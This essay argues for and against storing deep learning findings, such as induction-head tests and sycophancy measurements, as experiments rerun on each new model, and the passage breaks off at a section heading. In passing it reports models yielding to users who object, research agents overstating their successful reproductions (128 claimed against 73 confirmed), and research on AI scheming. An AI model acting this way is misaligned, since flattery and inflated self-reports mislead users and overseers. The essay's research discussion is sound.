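# Packaging deep learning findings as automated experiments that can be rerun on each new model

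## What it means to store a finding as a rerunnable experiment

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers called weights. Programmers choose an architecture, which is the layout of the calculations, and a training run then adjusts the weights little by little until the network does well on example data. The trained network is called a model. A language model takes text cut into short pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

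Most of what researchers know about neural networks comes from studying particular models. They might find, for example, that a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, or that one small part of it tracks names. The model's successor has new weights, and usually a different size, different data or a different training method, so the finding may not hold for it. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) list four changes that might break a finding: training settings, model size, architecture, and the language or medium of the data. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) raises the same doubt about a single model as its training continues.

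Even a repeat of the same training run gives a somewhat different model. Wang and colleagues broke the internal activity of Pythia-160M, a small language model, into simpler recurring patterns, and looked for the best match to each pattern in other models. The average correlation was 0.74 with Mamba, which has a different architecture, 0.76 with a second Pythia that differed only in its random seed, and 0.81 when they repeated the analysis on the first Pythia. By this measure, changing the architecture reduced the similarity only slightly more than changing the seed did.

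One response to all this is to keep the finding as a program and run the program again on each new model. Such a packaged experiment has seven parts:

- the claim, a sentence that could turn out to be false of some model;
- the inputs, or the code and random seed that generate them;
- the procedure, meaning what the program does with the model (ask it questions, read its internal values, delete a component, train it from scratch);
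- the metric, which turns the outcome into a number;
- the decision rule, which fixes in advance what numbers count for the claim and what numbers count against it;
- the model adapter, the code that loads one particular model, converts the inputs into its tokens and finds the internal values that the procedure needs;
- a record of the original result, so that a later user can check that the package still gives the old answer on the old model.

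The decision rule is the easiest part to leave out of a paper, because the researchers can see the answer in their own plot. A program that runs unattended on a model nobody has studied yet needs the rule written down.

### Reproduction, replication and rerun

Reproduction means obtaining a published result again with the original code, data and models. Replication means testing the published claim with a new implementation. Rerunning means applying a packaged experiment to a model it was not written for. A reproduction can keep succeeding on a model that nobody uses any more, so only a rerun tests whether the finding still holds for current systems.

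The literature uses the first two words inconsistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed, swapped its definitions of them in May 2020, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. Its current usage matches the one above, as does the usage in *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025). An older usage reverses the two meanings. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Chris Drummond: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." A survey of language research, *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021), compares definitions from six contexts and finds them incompatible.

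The same study has been described as both reproducibility and replicability. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, a 2020 article in The Gradient, Edward Raff described trying to implement 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. He succeeded with 162 and called this "independent reproducibility". Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) then classified the study as replicability in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*.

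Raff and colleagues also have a category called adaptability, which means applying the original code to new data. A rerun is similar, but it applies the original code to a new model. Of the 101 papers they reviewed, 4% dealt mainly with adaptability, and they consider this neglect one of the field's most glaring gaps.

### The test for induction heads

A small example shows how the parts fit together. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. At every position in the text, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that position and the earlier ones, and brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. A head "attends" to a position when it gives it a lot of weight.

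*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies attention heads that continue repeated patterns. When token A appears again in a text, an induction head attends to B, the token that followed the earlier A, and raises the probability that B comes next. This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies the identity of the previous token into each position, and the second, the induction head itself, uses that information to find the position after the earlier A.

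The packaged claim is that a given model contains at least one induction head. Rerunning the experiment does not test Olsson and colleagues' much larger hypothesis that such heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. Their evidence for that hypothesis in large models was correlational, and *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that later work found induction heads operating in parallel with other mechanisms.

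The program draws 25 random tokens, puts a start-of-sequence marker in front, and feeds the model the sequence twice. The tokens are random so that only the earlier copy indicates what comes next. In ordinary text, a head could also land on a plausible next word through common word pairings.

The procedure is to run the model once and save every head's attention weights. For the metric, let L be the length of the sequence, number the random tokens from 1 to 2L, and write A(i, j) for the weight that the head puts on position j when the model is at position i. The token at position i in the second copy first occurred at i − L, so the token that followed it stands at i − L + 1. The head's prefix-matching score is the average weight on those places:

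S = (1/L) × [A(L+1, 2) + A(L+2, 3) + … + A(2L, L+1)]

If the sequence is *lamp, river, seven, blue, lamp, river, seven, blue*, the term for the second *river* is its attention weight on the first *seven*. A perfect head scores 1, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) notes for its version of the score. A head that spreads its attention evenly would score about 0.03 with these lengths.

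Olsson and colleagues used four copies instead of two and averaged over ten sequences. Their appendix shows why it helps to store the code as well as the prose. Read literally, its description of the score counts the tokens that *preceded* the earlier occurrence, but their definition calls for the ones that followed it. They also mention in a footnote that some genuine prefix-matching heads score anomalously low without the start marker, and that they forgot the marker in a companion test. Someone rebuilding the experiment from the text could make either mistake without noticing.

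The remaining part is the decision rule, for which the original gives no number. Olsson and colleagues describe the scores as a continuum, with a clear subset of heads far above chance, so whoever packages the experiment has to choose a threshold. One candidate is 0.3, which about 3% of the heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B reached or exceeded in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). The rule might then be that the claim holds if at least one head scores 0.3 or more. This threshold is a convention, since a head at 0.28 hardly differs in kind from one at 0.32.

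The second choice in the rule is how to treat copying. The 2022 definition also requires that an induction head raise the probability of the token it attends to, which Olsson and colleagues measured with a separate copying score from −1 to 1. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that helps with translation scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. They counted it as an induction head, but a package that required at least 0.3 on both scores would exclude it.

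### Three possible outcomes

Running the test on a larger transformer requires only a new adapter that locates the attention weights. In *Induction Mosaic*, Nanda computed the score for about 40 open models, using a software library that loads each one by name. Some heads in Llama-3-8B reached 0.98, and three heads that Olsson and colleagues examined in their 13-billion-parameter model scored between 0.75 and 0.94. The claim *holds* for these larger transformers, and with modified inputs it also held for a model that processes speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) used random sequences of text tokens, speech tokens or a mixture, and found that the high-scoring heads were distributed similarly in all three cases.

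A column of ticks showing that a finding "holds" on each model can still leave out a good deal, including related kinds of attention head. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, computed a close variant of the score on ordinary text for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They found induction heads in all layers, but many of the later ones matched loosely. One attended from *gleam* to the line break after *dream* because the two words rhyme. The score counts only exact repeats of a token, so it does not track such heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes another kind, which copies a word's meaning rather than its tokens.

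The experiment gives the opposite result on a transformer with a single layer. The program can compute scores for the model's attention heads, but they stay low because the mechanism needs two heads in different layers, so the claim *fails*. This failure is informative, because when Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single head could combine information from neighbouring tokens, one-layer models did develop the in-context learning they had lacked.

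Mamba, by contrast, is a state space model. It carries a running summary of the text forward from token to token and has no attention heads. It therefore has no attention weights to average, so the score is undefined and the right entry is *does not apply*. An easy mistake in code is to take the highest score from an empty list and fall back on zero. The program will then report that Mamba has no induction heads, in the same format as the result for the one-layer transformer, and some readers will conclude that Mamba can't do induction.

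That conclusion would be false. Wang and colleagues traced how a 130-million-parameter Mamba continues repeated patterns and found essentially the same algorithm in other components. A short convolution, a small filter that mixes each token with the few before it, merges A and B and writes them into the model's running summary one position late. When A returns, the model retrieves B from that summary.

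Even a carefully adapted test can lead to mistakes. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to read a list of keys and values, followed by one of the keys, and produce that key's value. They corrupted the key in the list, which ruins the answer, and then restored the original internal state at a single position to see whether the right answer came back. If restoring the value's position repairs the answer, the model had stored the pairing there, as induction predicts. In the largest attention model, corruption lowered the probability of the right answer from 100% to about 5%, and restoring the value's position returned it to 100%. In the largest Mamba, the probability fell from 90% to 5% and stayed at 5% when the value's position was restored, but restoring the final query position brought it back to 90%.

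The first verdict was that Mamba does not use induction. Arora and colleagues reversed it after examining the short convolution inside the layer. The convolution was moving the key forward, and in nine of the ten working models it moved the key to the *next* key rather than to the value. They decided that this still met their definition of induction, which requires an association step and a retrieval step but doesn't specify a location. The first test could be computed on Mamba, but it returned "fails" because it looked between layers and the association happened inside one. No program can flag that kind of error by itself. One warning sign is that a model does the task well but the test detects no mechanism for it. On a new architecture, a "fails" of that kind should stay provisional.

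Mamba can be tested too, but it needs a different test. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares the model's running summaries at matching positions in a repeated sequence. Those similarities need their own threshold instead of 0.3. *Mamba* (2023), the paper that introduced the architecture, has an "induction heads" task that checks only whether the model outputs the right token. Any language model can take that test, but it shows only that the model copies, not how it does so.

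Recording untestable models separately from failures matters more as reruns accumulate. Suppose a package has been run on ten models and returned six "holds" and one "fails", and the test could not run on the other three because they have no attention. The finding held in six of the seven models where the test could run. If the other three are logged as failures, the result becomes six of ten, and the finding seems to be weakening when only the share of models the test can measure has changed.

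### Four kinds of package

The induction test reads a model's internals with a fixed recipe. Other packages ask for less access, or for much more work.

Behavioural tests give a model questions or tasks and score its replies. Because they need only the model's outputs, their adapters are simple and they can run on commercial models whose weights are secret.

A circuit search starts from a task and looks for the subset of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on it, whereas the induction test scores every head for one known pattern. The resulting claim is about a mechanism, so two runs have to agree on the mechanism as well as the score.

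In a training sweep, the package trains the models itself because the claim is about what happens as size, data or architecture varies. Arora and colleagues trained about 200 models for each of their experiments. Each model took between half an hour and five hours to train, and the total was less than 10,000 GPU hours.

The last kind uses an agent, a language model that writes and runs code over many steps. Part of the package may then be only a written description, which the agent has to turn into a working program. Kim and colleagues tested this ability by deleting functions from the published code of four papers and asking agents to fill the gaps and run the experiments. Under their decision rule, an attempt passes if every result is within 5% of the original code's result.

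## The case that cheap reruns make obsolescence tolerable

The main reason to do the extra work of packaging a finding is that studies of AI models go out of date quickly. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. In the median study, the newest model tested had been public for 281 days when the results came out. In 35 of the 40, at least one tested model already had a successor in the same family, but only three studies clearly reran any of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these figures describe only those 40.

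*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. But many of the testing dates were estimates, and among the 746 papers that stated a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

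Faster publication would narrow this gap but not close it. The alternative is to accept that findings become outdated and make the experiments easy to rerun.

### Who argues for it

Several groups hold parts of this view. When Anthropic announced Bloom, a tool that generates behavioural tests, it wrote that evaluations take a long time to develop and then "run the risk of becoming obsolete". Newer models may have trained on the test, or become too capable for it to measure anything. Anthropic's remedy is to use the tool to generate new tests faster, rather than rerun the old ones. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) likewise presents a benchmark of paper reproduction that keeps its method but replaces its test items, so that it "can be rebuilt yearly" from new conference papers.

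Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal components produce its behaviour. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the computer scientist Chenhao Tan (2025) called it a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and some compute, researchers can test a claim causally by removing a component and observing the effect, and software toolkits already exist. These features would also make reruns easier, but Tan was discussing the automation of new research, and added that the bottleneck had moved to reviewing the agents' work and deciding whether to trust it.

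In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the paper with a package of claims, code, raw results and failed attempts. They argue that "artifacts authored today remain valid as agents advance", because a complete package holds everything a more capable agent would need. In their tests, agents given the package succeeded at 64.4% of reproduction work, compared with 57.4% for agents given the paper and its code. Their argument is about reproduction, not about whether the claim holds for the next model.

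In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) comes closer to the full thesis, but only for behaviour, not mechanisms. Parikh sends a fixed set of prompts to models from many companies and describes the tests as "cheap enough to re-run on every release". The median cost was three cents per model for tests that only ask questions, and about two dollars for each coding agent.

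The other is the political scientist Andrew Hall, who had an AI agent repeat a 2020 study of voting by mail and extend it with later data. This took less than an hour and cost about ten dollars. In *The 100x Research Institution*, Hall imagines "living research that never goes stale", with important findings kept up as "maintained infrastructure". Most of his examples go out of date because of new elections or new bills, but one is a test of political bias that would run on every major AI model after each update.

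### The argument

Together, these positions make a stronger case than any of them does alone. A finding need not be permanent, the argument goes, if anyone can get the current version on demand. A country's unemployment rate is out of date within months, but people don't consider the survey wasted, because the statistical office keeps the questionnaire and runs it again. On this view, a sentence such as "language models give in when users object" reports a measurement taken on a particular date, and the lasting product is the procedure and the growing series of measurements.

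The series can also show which findings persist across model generations. In July 2026 Parikh gave 45 models 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and varied the user's wording between neutral ("Is Luna the better choice?"), confident ("Luna is the better choice, right?") and tentative (ending in "maybe?"). Models agreed more with the tentative user than with the confident one, and newer models tended to agree less with the confident user than when the question was neutral.

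By October the study had grown to 106 models and three wordings of the question, at about a dollar per model. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) reports that at least 102 models preferred the tentative user under each wording. The trend towards newer models resisting confident users depended more on the wording. It held in five of six model families under the original wording, but when the neutral question became "Should I go with Luna?", both old and new models resisted the confident version, and release order no longer predicted how strongly.

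Advocates of reruns hope for this kind of sorting, but here it depended largely on the new wordings. A package that only reran its original prompts on the extra models would have left the trend mostly intact and missed the limits that the new wordings exposed. Still, varying a prompt is much easier when the rest of the experiment already runs.

Finally, a failed rerun is itself informative. It can mean that models have changed or that the original analysis was faulty, and a package can help distinguish these because researchers can run the same procedure on the old data. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) does this for a claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. The earlier evidence included metaphors about time that seemed to fall into just two clusters. Responses from fifteen mostly newer models formed more than two,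 so perhaps newer models were more varied. The researchers then obtained the original responses, from 43 older models, and found more than two clusters there as well at nearly every setting they tried. This suggests that the original analysis was at fault, rather than that newer models had fixed the problem. The researchers could run this check only because the original team shared its data privately, whereas anyone could have run it if the data had been in a package.

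A rerun is even more informative when researchers write down their predictions first. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that agreement between models keeps rising while their agreement with human readers levels off. The researchers made four predictions before testing four models that were not in the original analysis. Two predictions held and two failed. Results for the models in both analyses matched to within 0.00012, so a change in the measurement could not explain the failures.

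### A simple cost model

How cheap is a cheap rerun? The figures below are illustrative, and none of them is an estimate for a real project.

Suppose that a finding cost 60,000 dollars to discover and that turning it into a package costs another 15,000. Each new generation of models then requires one rerun, with 200 dollars of compute and 2,000 dollars of human checking. There is also a 30% chance that something breaks and needs a 5,000-dollar repair. The expected cost per generation is

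200 + 0.3 × 5,000 + 2,000 = 3,700 dollars,

and over six generations the package costs

15,000 + 6 × 3,700 = 37,200 dollars.

Rediscovering the finding each time would cost 6 × 60,000 = 360,000 dollars, almost ten times as much. Neither total includes the original discovery, which is already paid for. The package pays for itself at the first new generation, when it has cost 18,700 dollars and rediscovery would have cost 60,000.

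This calculation assumes that every rerun either gives the right answer or visibly breaks. Suppose each generation also has a 20% chance of producing a wrong answer that nobody notices, and that acting on it costs $100,000, perhaps because a company removes a safeguard it still needed. That adds an expected $20,000 per generation and brings the total to $157,200.

| Item | Per generation (dollars) | Over six generations (dollars) | Share of total |
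|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | paid once | 15,000 | 9.5% |
| Compute | 200 | 1,200 | 0.8% |
| Human checking | 2,000 | 12,000 | 7.6% |
| Expected repairs | 1,500 | 9,000 | 5.7% |
| Expected undetected errors | 20,000 | 120,000 | 76.3% |
| Total | | 157,200 | |

Free compute would save 1,200 dollars over the six generations, while halving the 20% chance of an undetected error would save 60,000 dollars. Doubling the spending on human checks would be worthwhile if it cut that chance to below 18%.

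The package is still cheaper after including the error term, even though the comparison favors rediscovery by assuming that a fresh study never goes wrong. Under that assumption, rediscovery would be cheaper only if the package's chance of an undetected error exceeded about 54% per generation.

### How realistic the inputs are

The compute figure is far too high for Parikh's tests but far too low for some others. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists costs from under $1 to almost $11,000 for evaluating a single model or agent. One attempt at PaperBench, which asks agents to rebuild 20 machine learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. Running it eight times to measure reliability would cost $76,000. Rediscovery would need similar runs, so a package might still be cheaper, but few groups could afford that much for each generation of models.

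Trimming the test helps much less in these cases. Researchers have cut the compute for fixed question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but the factor for agent benchmarks is only 2 to 3.5. The claim that compute hardly matters therefore holds for packages that ask questions or briefly inspect a model's internals, but not for those that run agents for hours or train many models. The problem may ease a little over time. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* points out that a given level of capability gets cheaper to run after it first appears.

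Packaging may cost less than 15,000 dollars. *Paper2Agent* (Miao, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turned the code for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of DNA variants, into 22 ready-made tools. The conversion took around three hours on a laptop, without human intervention. However, the code already had a tutorial with known answers, and the system did not have to decide what result would count against a scientific claim.

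Repairs could also take less work as packages accumulate. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, used an AI-assisted workflow to rerun the code behind political science papers, and fully reproduced 237 of the 251 whose materials they could access. When a type of failure recurred, they added the fix to the workflow as a general rule for later papers. Interpretability code may be harder to keep running. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, examined 30 interpretability projects, some by people and some by agents, and found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of them. Given that rate, a 30% chance of repair looks optimistic, although many of the failures were small.

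Human checking is harder to reduce. Hall's agent finished in under an hour, but a doctoral student then spent several days verifying its work. At 65 dollars an hour, Hall's figure for a graduate student, the model's allowance of 2,000 dollars covers about 31 hours, which is about right for an audit of that kind. Bai and colleagues' reviewers needed only 2.2 hours per task. Anthropic says of its own attempt to automate safety research that progress is "still bottlenecked by human researcher time".

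The error term is the least certain number and has the most influence on the total. In Bai and colleagues' study, human reviewers and an AI checker together found 138 problems, of which the humans missed 51 and the AI checker missed 20. Agents' reports on their own work are a poor substitute for either, since Salunkhe and colleagues' agents claimed 128 successful reproductions and an audit confirmed 73. Both results make an error rate of zero implausible, but neither measures the chance that a rerun's conclusion is wrong, because many problems don't change the conclusion.

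### Rerunning only some findings

Iacono thinks that a full rerun after every release would be "costly, disruptive and often unnecessary". Rankings and statements about what AI cannot do go out of date quickly, but a pattern of errors may persist even when the overall score changes. Findings about how people learn from AI or come to trust it often last longer. When a claim is both important and likely to change, Iacono suggests retesting only a small set of revealing cases chosen in advance, such as the hardest items or the most dangerous failures.

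The cost model supports this advice when the package is compared with what people usually do. Hardly anyone rediscovers a finding for every generation of models; most people keep citing the old result, which costs nothing until it misleads someone. If a misleading old result also costs 100,000 dollars, the package, at 26,200 dollars per generation with errors included, is worth having only if the old result has more than a 26% chance of being wrong in a typical generation. The chance could easily be that high for a finding about a fast-changing behaviour. It is probably lower for a finding that has held for five generations in a row, so its owners could rerun it less often.

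### What the view must assume

The argument holds only if an unchanged prompt measures the same property in a new model as it did in the old one. Parikh warns that if developers have trained their models on requests of roughly the tested form, a fixed test "will read as cured" while the same models still give way to a tentative user. The test still runs without error, so nobody repairs it, and the mistake goes into the most expensive row of the table.

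The software must also work on new models, and when it doesn't, the failure must be visible. In the cost model, an induction-head test that crashes on Mamba costs 5,000 dollars to repair. If the test instead returns a score of zero and someone believes it, the cost is 100,000 dollars.

A person or agent needs access to the model, as well as money, to rerun the package. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret, so outsiders can't test its internals. They also withdraw old models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that research on a retired closed model "expires" with it, because nobody can replicate the work. Researchers also can't go back to the old model for comparison when a rerun fails. Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026) therefore proposes a public archive of every transcript, so that at least the old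 answers survive.

Finally, someone must be able to interpret the result. Miao and colleagues asked their AlphaGenome agent why a particular DNA variant is associated with LDL cholesterol. The agent chose the gene *SORT1*, whereas the original paper had emphasised *CELSR2* and *PSRC1*. Miao and colleagues count this difference as a strength because it offers a "systematic way to revisit conclusions across many studies". But all three genes scored above 0.999 out of 1 on the agent's own measure, with *SORT1* slightly the lowest, and separate data on gene activity in the liver supported all three. Choosing between the original answer and the rerun's answer therefore still required a geneticist.

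## The case that rerunning an experiment does not preserve its finding

In the cost model, undetected errors made up about three quarters of the total. Much of the case against reruns is about where those errors come from and why a package can't catch them. Its four arguments draw on educational testing, the sociology of physics and an old dispute about sharing code, and defenders of reruns have a serious answer to each.

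### The assumptions behind a score

A test score supports a conclusion only with the help of assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) stands for the scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions and I for the inference. A rerun brings new scores but keeps the old assumptions. One of these is that the test data are independent of the model, which is false if the model trained on the test. Publishing a package together with its inputs makes that more likely for every later model.

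The scores may not show that an assumption has failed. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and first examined later. Until that date, every emerald examined fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colors for emeralds first examined afterward.

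Suppose a packaged experiment tests models by replying to their correct answers with the same sentence, "I don't think that's right", and ten models in a row back down. This result fits both the claim that models yield to users who object and the narrower claim that models yield to that sentence. The two claims lead to different predictions for an eleventh model whose developer has trained it to keep its answer when it receives that sentence, which is the case Parikh warned about.

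Running a test more often does not correct a flaw in what it measures. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark that has very stable rankings but takes its problems from a popular tutorial site. The top models are the ones that trained on the site, so the benchmark measures memory for particular solutions. Adding more problems from the same site would only measure that memory more precisely.

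The best reply is to list the assumptions, test them, and narrow the claim to what the tests support. Freiesleben and Zezulka show this with ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into categories. When researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The ranking of 16 models was also almost identical on other image collections. The claim that one model is better than another therefore held on new data, even though a claim like "this model makes 5% errors on photographs" did not.

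For packages, this suggests that a decision rule comparing two models is safer than a fixed threshold. A comparison isn't enough for every finding, because someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs the level, not the rank. Still, Reynolds counts a rerun on a new family of systems among the kinds of evidence that justify extending a claim, along with background knowledge and deliberate changes to the test.

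### Whether the finding or the instrument failed

Suppose the eleventh model does not back down, and nobody knows whether its developer trained it on the test. The result could mean either that the model lacks the weakness or that the test can no longer detect it. The sociologist Harry Collins found the same difficulty in physics and called it the experimenter's regress.

*My Eureka Moment* (Collins, 2010) describes two studies from the early 1970s, the first of which was about a new kind of laser. Scientists who tried to build the laser from published papers often failed, and succeeded only after visiting a laboratory that had a working one, because part of the skill was tacit, meaning that the people who had it could not put it in writing. But everyone could tell when a laser worked, because concrete smoked when the beam hit it.

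The second study was about gravitational waves, which the physicist Joseph Weber said he had detected with large metal bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Collins realised that there was no equivalent of the smoking concrete. Physicists needed a working detector to learn whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth. But to know that a detector worked, they had to know what it should register, which depended on whether such waves were reaching the Earth.

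Machine learning has tacit knowledge too. Raff reported in The Gradient that he emailed 50 authors with questions while trying to implement their papers. He succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors did not. Authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, but the gap is very large. A package reduces the problem by storing the code, but whoever writes the adapter for a new architecture still has to understand what the code was meant to detect.

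The obvious solution is to calibrate the instrument by feeding it a signal of known strength. A package's stored result serves a similar purpose, but it shows only that the test works on the old model. *Changing Order* (Collins, 1985) raises the same objection to the electrical pulses that physicists used to calibrate their gravitational-wave bar detectors, because a critic could deny that a pulse mimics a gravitational wave. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, one researcher did object that a pulse acts on one end of the bar, while a wave acts on all of it.

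In *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981), Collins argues that the dispute over Weber's results ended because of forthright publications that treated ambiguous results as clear refutations, beginning with one by the physicist Richard Garwin. Allan Franklin, who answered Collins in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), thinks that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists. Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs, and they still found nothing when they analysed their own recordings by his preferred method. Their detectors registered calibration pulses that his method missed. Weber also admitted a programming error that had produced false detections, and he had reported matching signals in recordings made four hours apart.

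This history is encouraging for defenders of packages, because shared programs and data did much to settle the dispute. Franklin adds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the case is not typical of physics. Collins denies having argued that replication is impossible or that Weber's critics were irrational. After the detection of gravitational waves in 2015, he wrote in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018) that physicists could in future judge an experiment's competence by its outcome.

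Neural networks also allow a kind of calibration that Weber's critics could not attempt. The AIMS Lab suggests changing a model's training to change the property itself, then checking whether the scores change too. A researcher could train a copy of the eleventh model to back down more often and run the package on it. If the score doesn't move, the package has failed as a measure. If it does move, the original verdict of "fails" becomes more believable, though a critic can still say that weakness trained in on purpose differs from weakness that arises naturally. This check costs more than a rerun and requires permission to train the model.

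Some doubt will always remain, but *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) points out that science has never had a procedure for deciding whether a hypothesis is true, and argues that automated research should not wait for a perfect one. The regress is most damaging where researchers disagree about what a positive result would look like. The induction-head test on an ordinary transformer resembles the laser, since anyone can see whether the model continues a repeated pattern. A test for hidden goals is closer to Weber's bar, because researchers can disagree about what would count as detecting one.

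### Results without an explanation

In *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, Drummond (2009) argues that repeating an experiment exactly, with the original materials, is worth little to science even when it works perfectly. He sees much more value in reaching the same result through a different experiment. In his older usage, the first is "replicability" and the second is "reproducibility".

Drummond's example is the speed of light. In the 1670s the astronomer Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Io, one of Jupiter's moons, depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and inferred that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred explanations based on Jupiter's own orbit. More than fifty years later James Bradley found unexpected shifts in the apparent positions of stars, which a finite speed of light also explained, and this convinced nearly everyone. Watching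 Io again through the same telescope would not have ruled out the rival explanations. Drummond concludes that a second experiment has more power the more it differs from the first, and that scientists finally accept an idea, not an experiment.

A rerun changes only the model, so it can show that a result was not peculiar to one model but cannot rule out that the test produced it. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a case from sociology in which 160 submitted models tried to predict life outcomes for teenagers in a long-running survey. The best score was 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Running more models on the same survey might have seemed to confirm that life outcomes are unpredictable. But interviews with 40 of the children and their families found influences that the survey had not recorded, and a different study predicted the hourly wages of people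 in their forties with a score of 0.53.

A little statistics shows why repeating one test adds less than it seems to. Let σ² be the variance of the error in one run, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two runs. The average of n runs then has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Averaging ten runs with independent errors reduces the variance to 10% of a single run's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because every run shares the same prompts and scoring code, ten runs reduce it only to 55%, and a thousand runs to about 50%. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes a similar effect in a model of AI-assisted research, where extra AI studies help at first by cancelling random noise, but beyond some point their shared errors outweigh the gain.

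A table of results also doesn't explain why a finding holds. Knowing that it held in ten models gives little guidance about an eleventh with a new architecture. Arora and colleagues, by contrast, knew which part of Mamba to examine because they had an account of how induction works. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites a comparison between research on AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, and the ape-language studies of the 1970s. The worry is that researchers will credit AI systems with human-like strategy without adequate theory or controls, and rerunning the same test would supply neither.

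Defenders of rerunning experiments can answer that explanations also go out of date, and that measurements often outlast them. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes how experiments on the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation, continued through three successive theories of physics. Einstein and Wander de Haas stopped looking for errors when their value matched their theory, so a good explanation may have misled them. Others had to repeat the experiment many times to establish a value that contradicted the theory.

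The same entry quotes the philosopher Robert Ackermann, who says that an instrument that reads 2 will still read 2 after a change of theory, even if scientists now interpret the reading differently. This is a fair defence of keeping the instrument. But it also supports much of Drummond's argument, because only the reading survives the change, and the finding was how people interpreted that reading.

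### Which questions researchers choose

Even if every rerun is correct, researchers who get credit for packages will choose questions that fit into packages. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes this point about AI tools in general, which need a number to optimise. In battery research, for example, a system may improve how well a material conducts ions without accounting for whether anyone can manufacture or recycle it. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) describes a further step, in which developers optimise for a benchmark until the capability comes to mean whatever the benchmark can detect.

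*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, provides the largest body of evidence, an analysis of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but their papers collectively covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics and were concentrated in areas with plentiful data. The study excluded computer science, and most of the AI it covered was older machine learning.

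Research agents show a similar preference. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) asked an author of a paper on planning in neural networks to rate 24 proposals by agents for research beyond that paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 and said they dwelt on minor details. This is one person's opinion of proposals in their own specialty, but it is consistent with the general complaint.

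However, a cheap tool can free people to work on neglected questions. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examines the effect of the 2021 release of hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold2. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on other proteins. Early drug development showed no such shift.

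Some narrowing may also be healthy. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that early AI researchers promised to solve vision and translation within a few years, and that the US defence research agency DARPA responded in the late 1980s by funding well-defined problems with hidden test data. This made progress visible for the first time. None of this evidence is about packaged experiments, so the direction of their effect is still unknown.

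### Better measurement or human judgement

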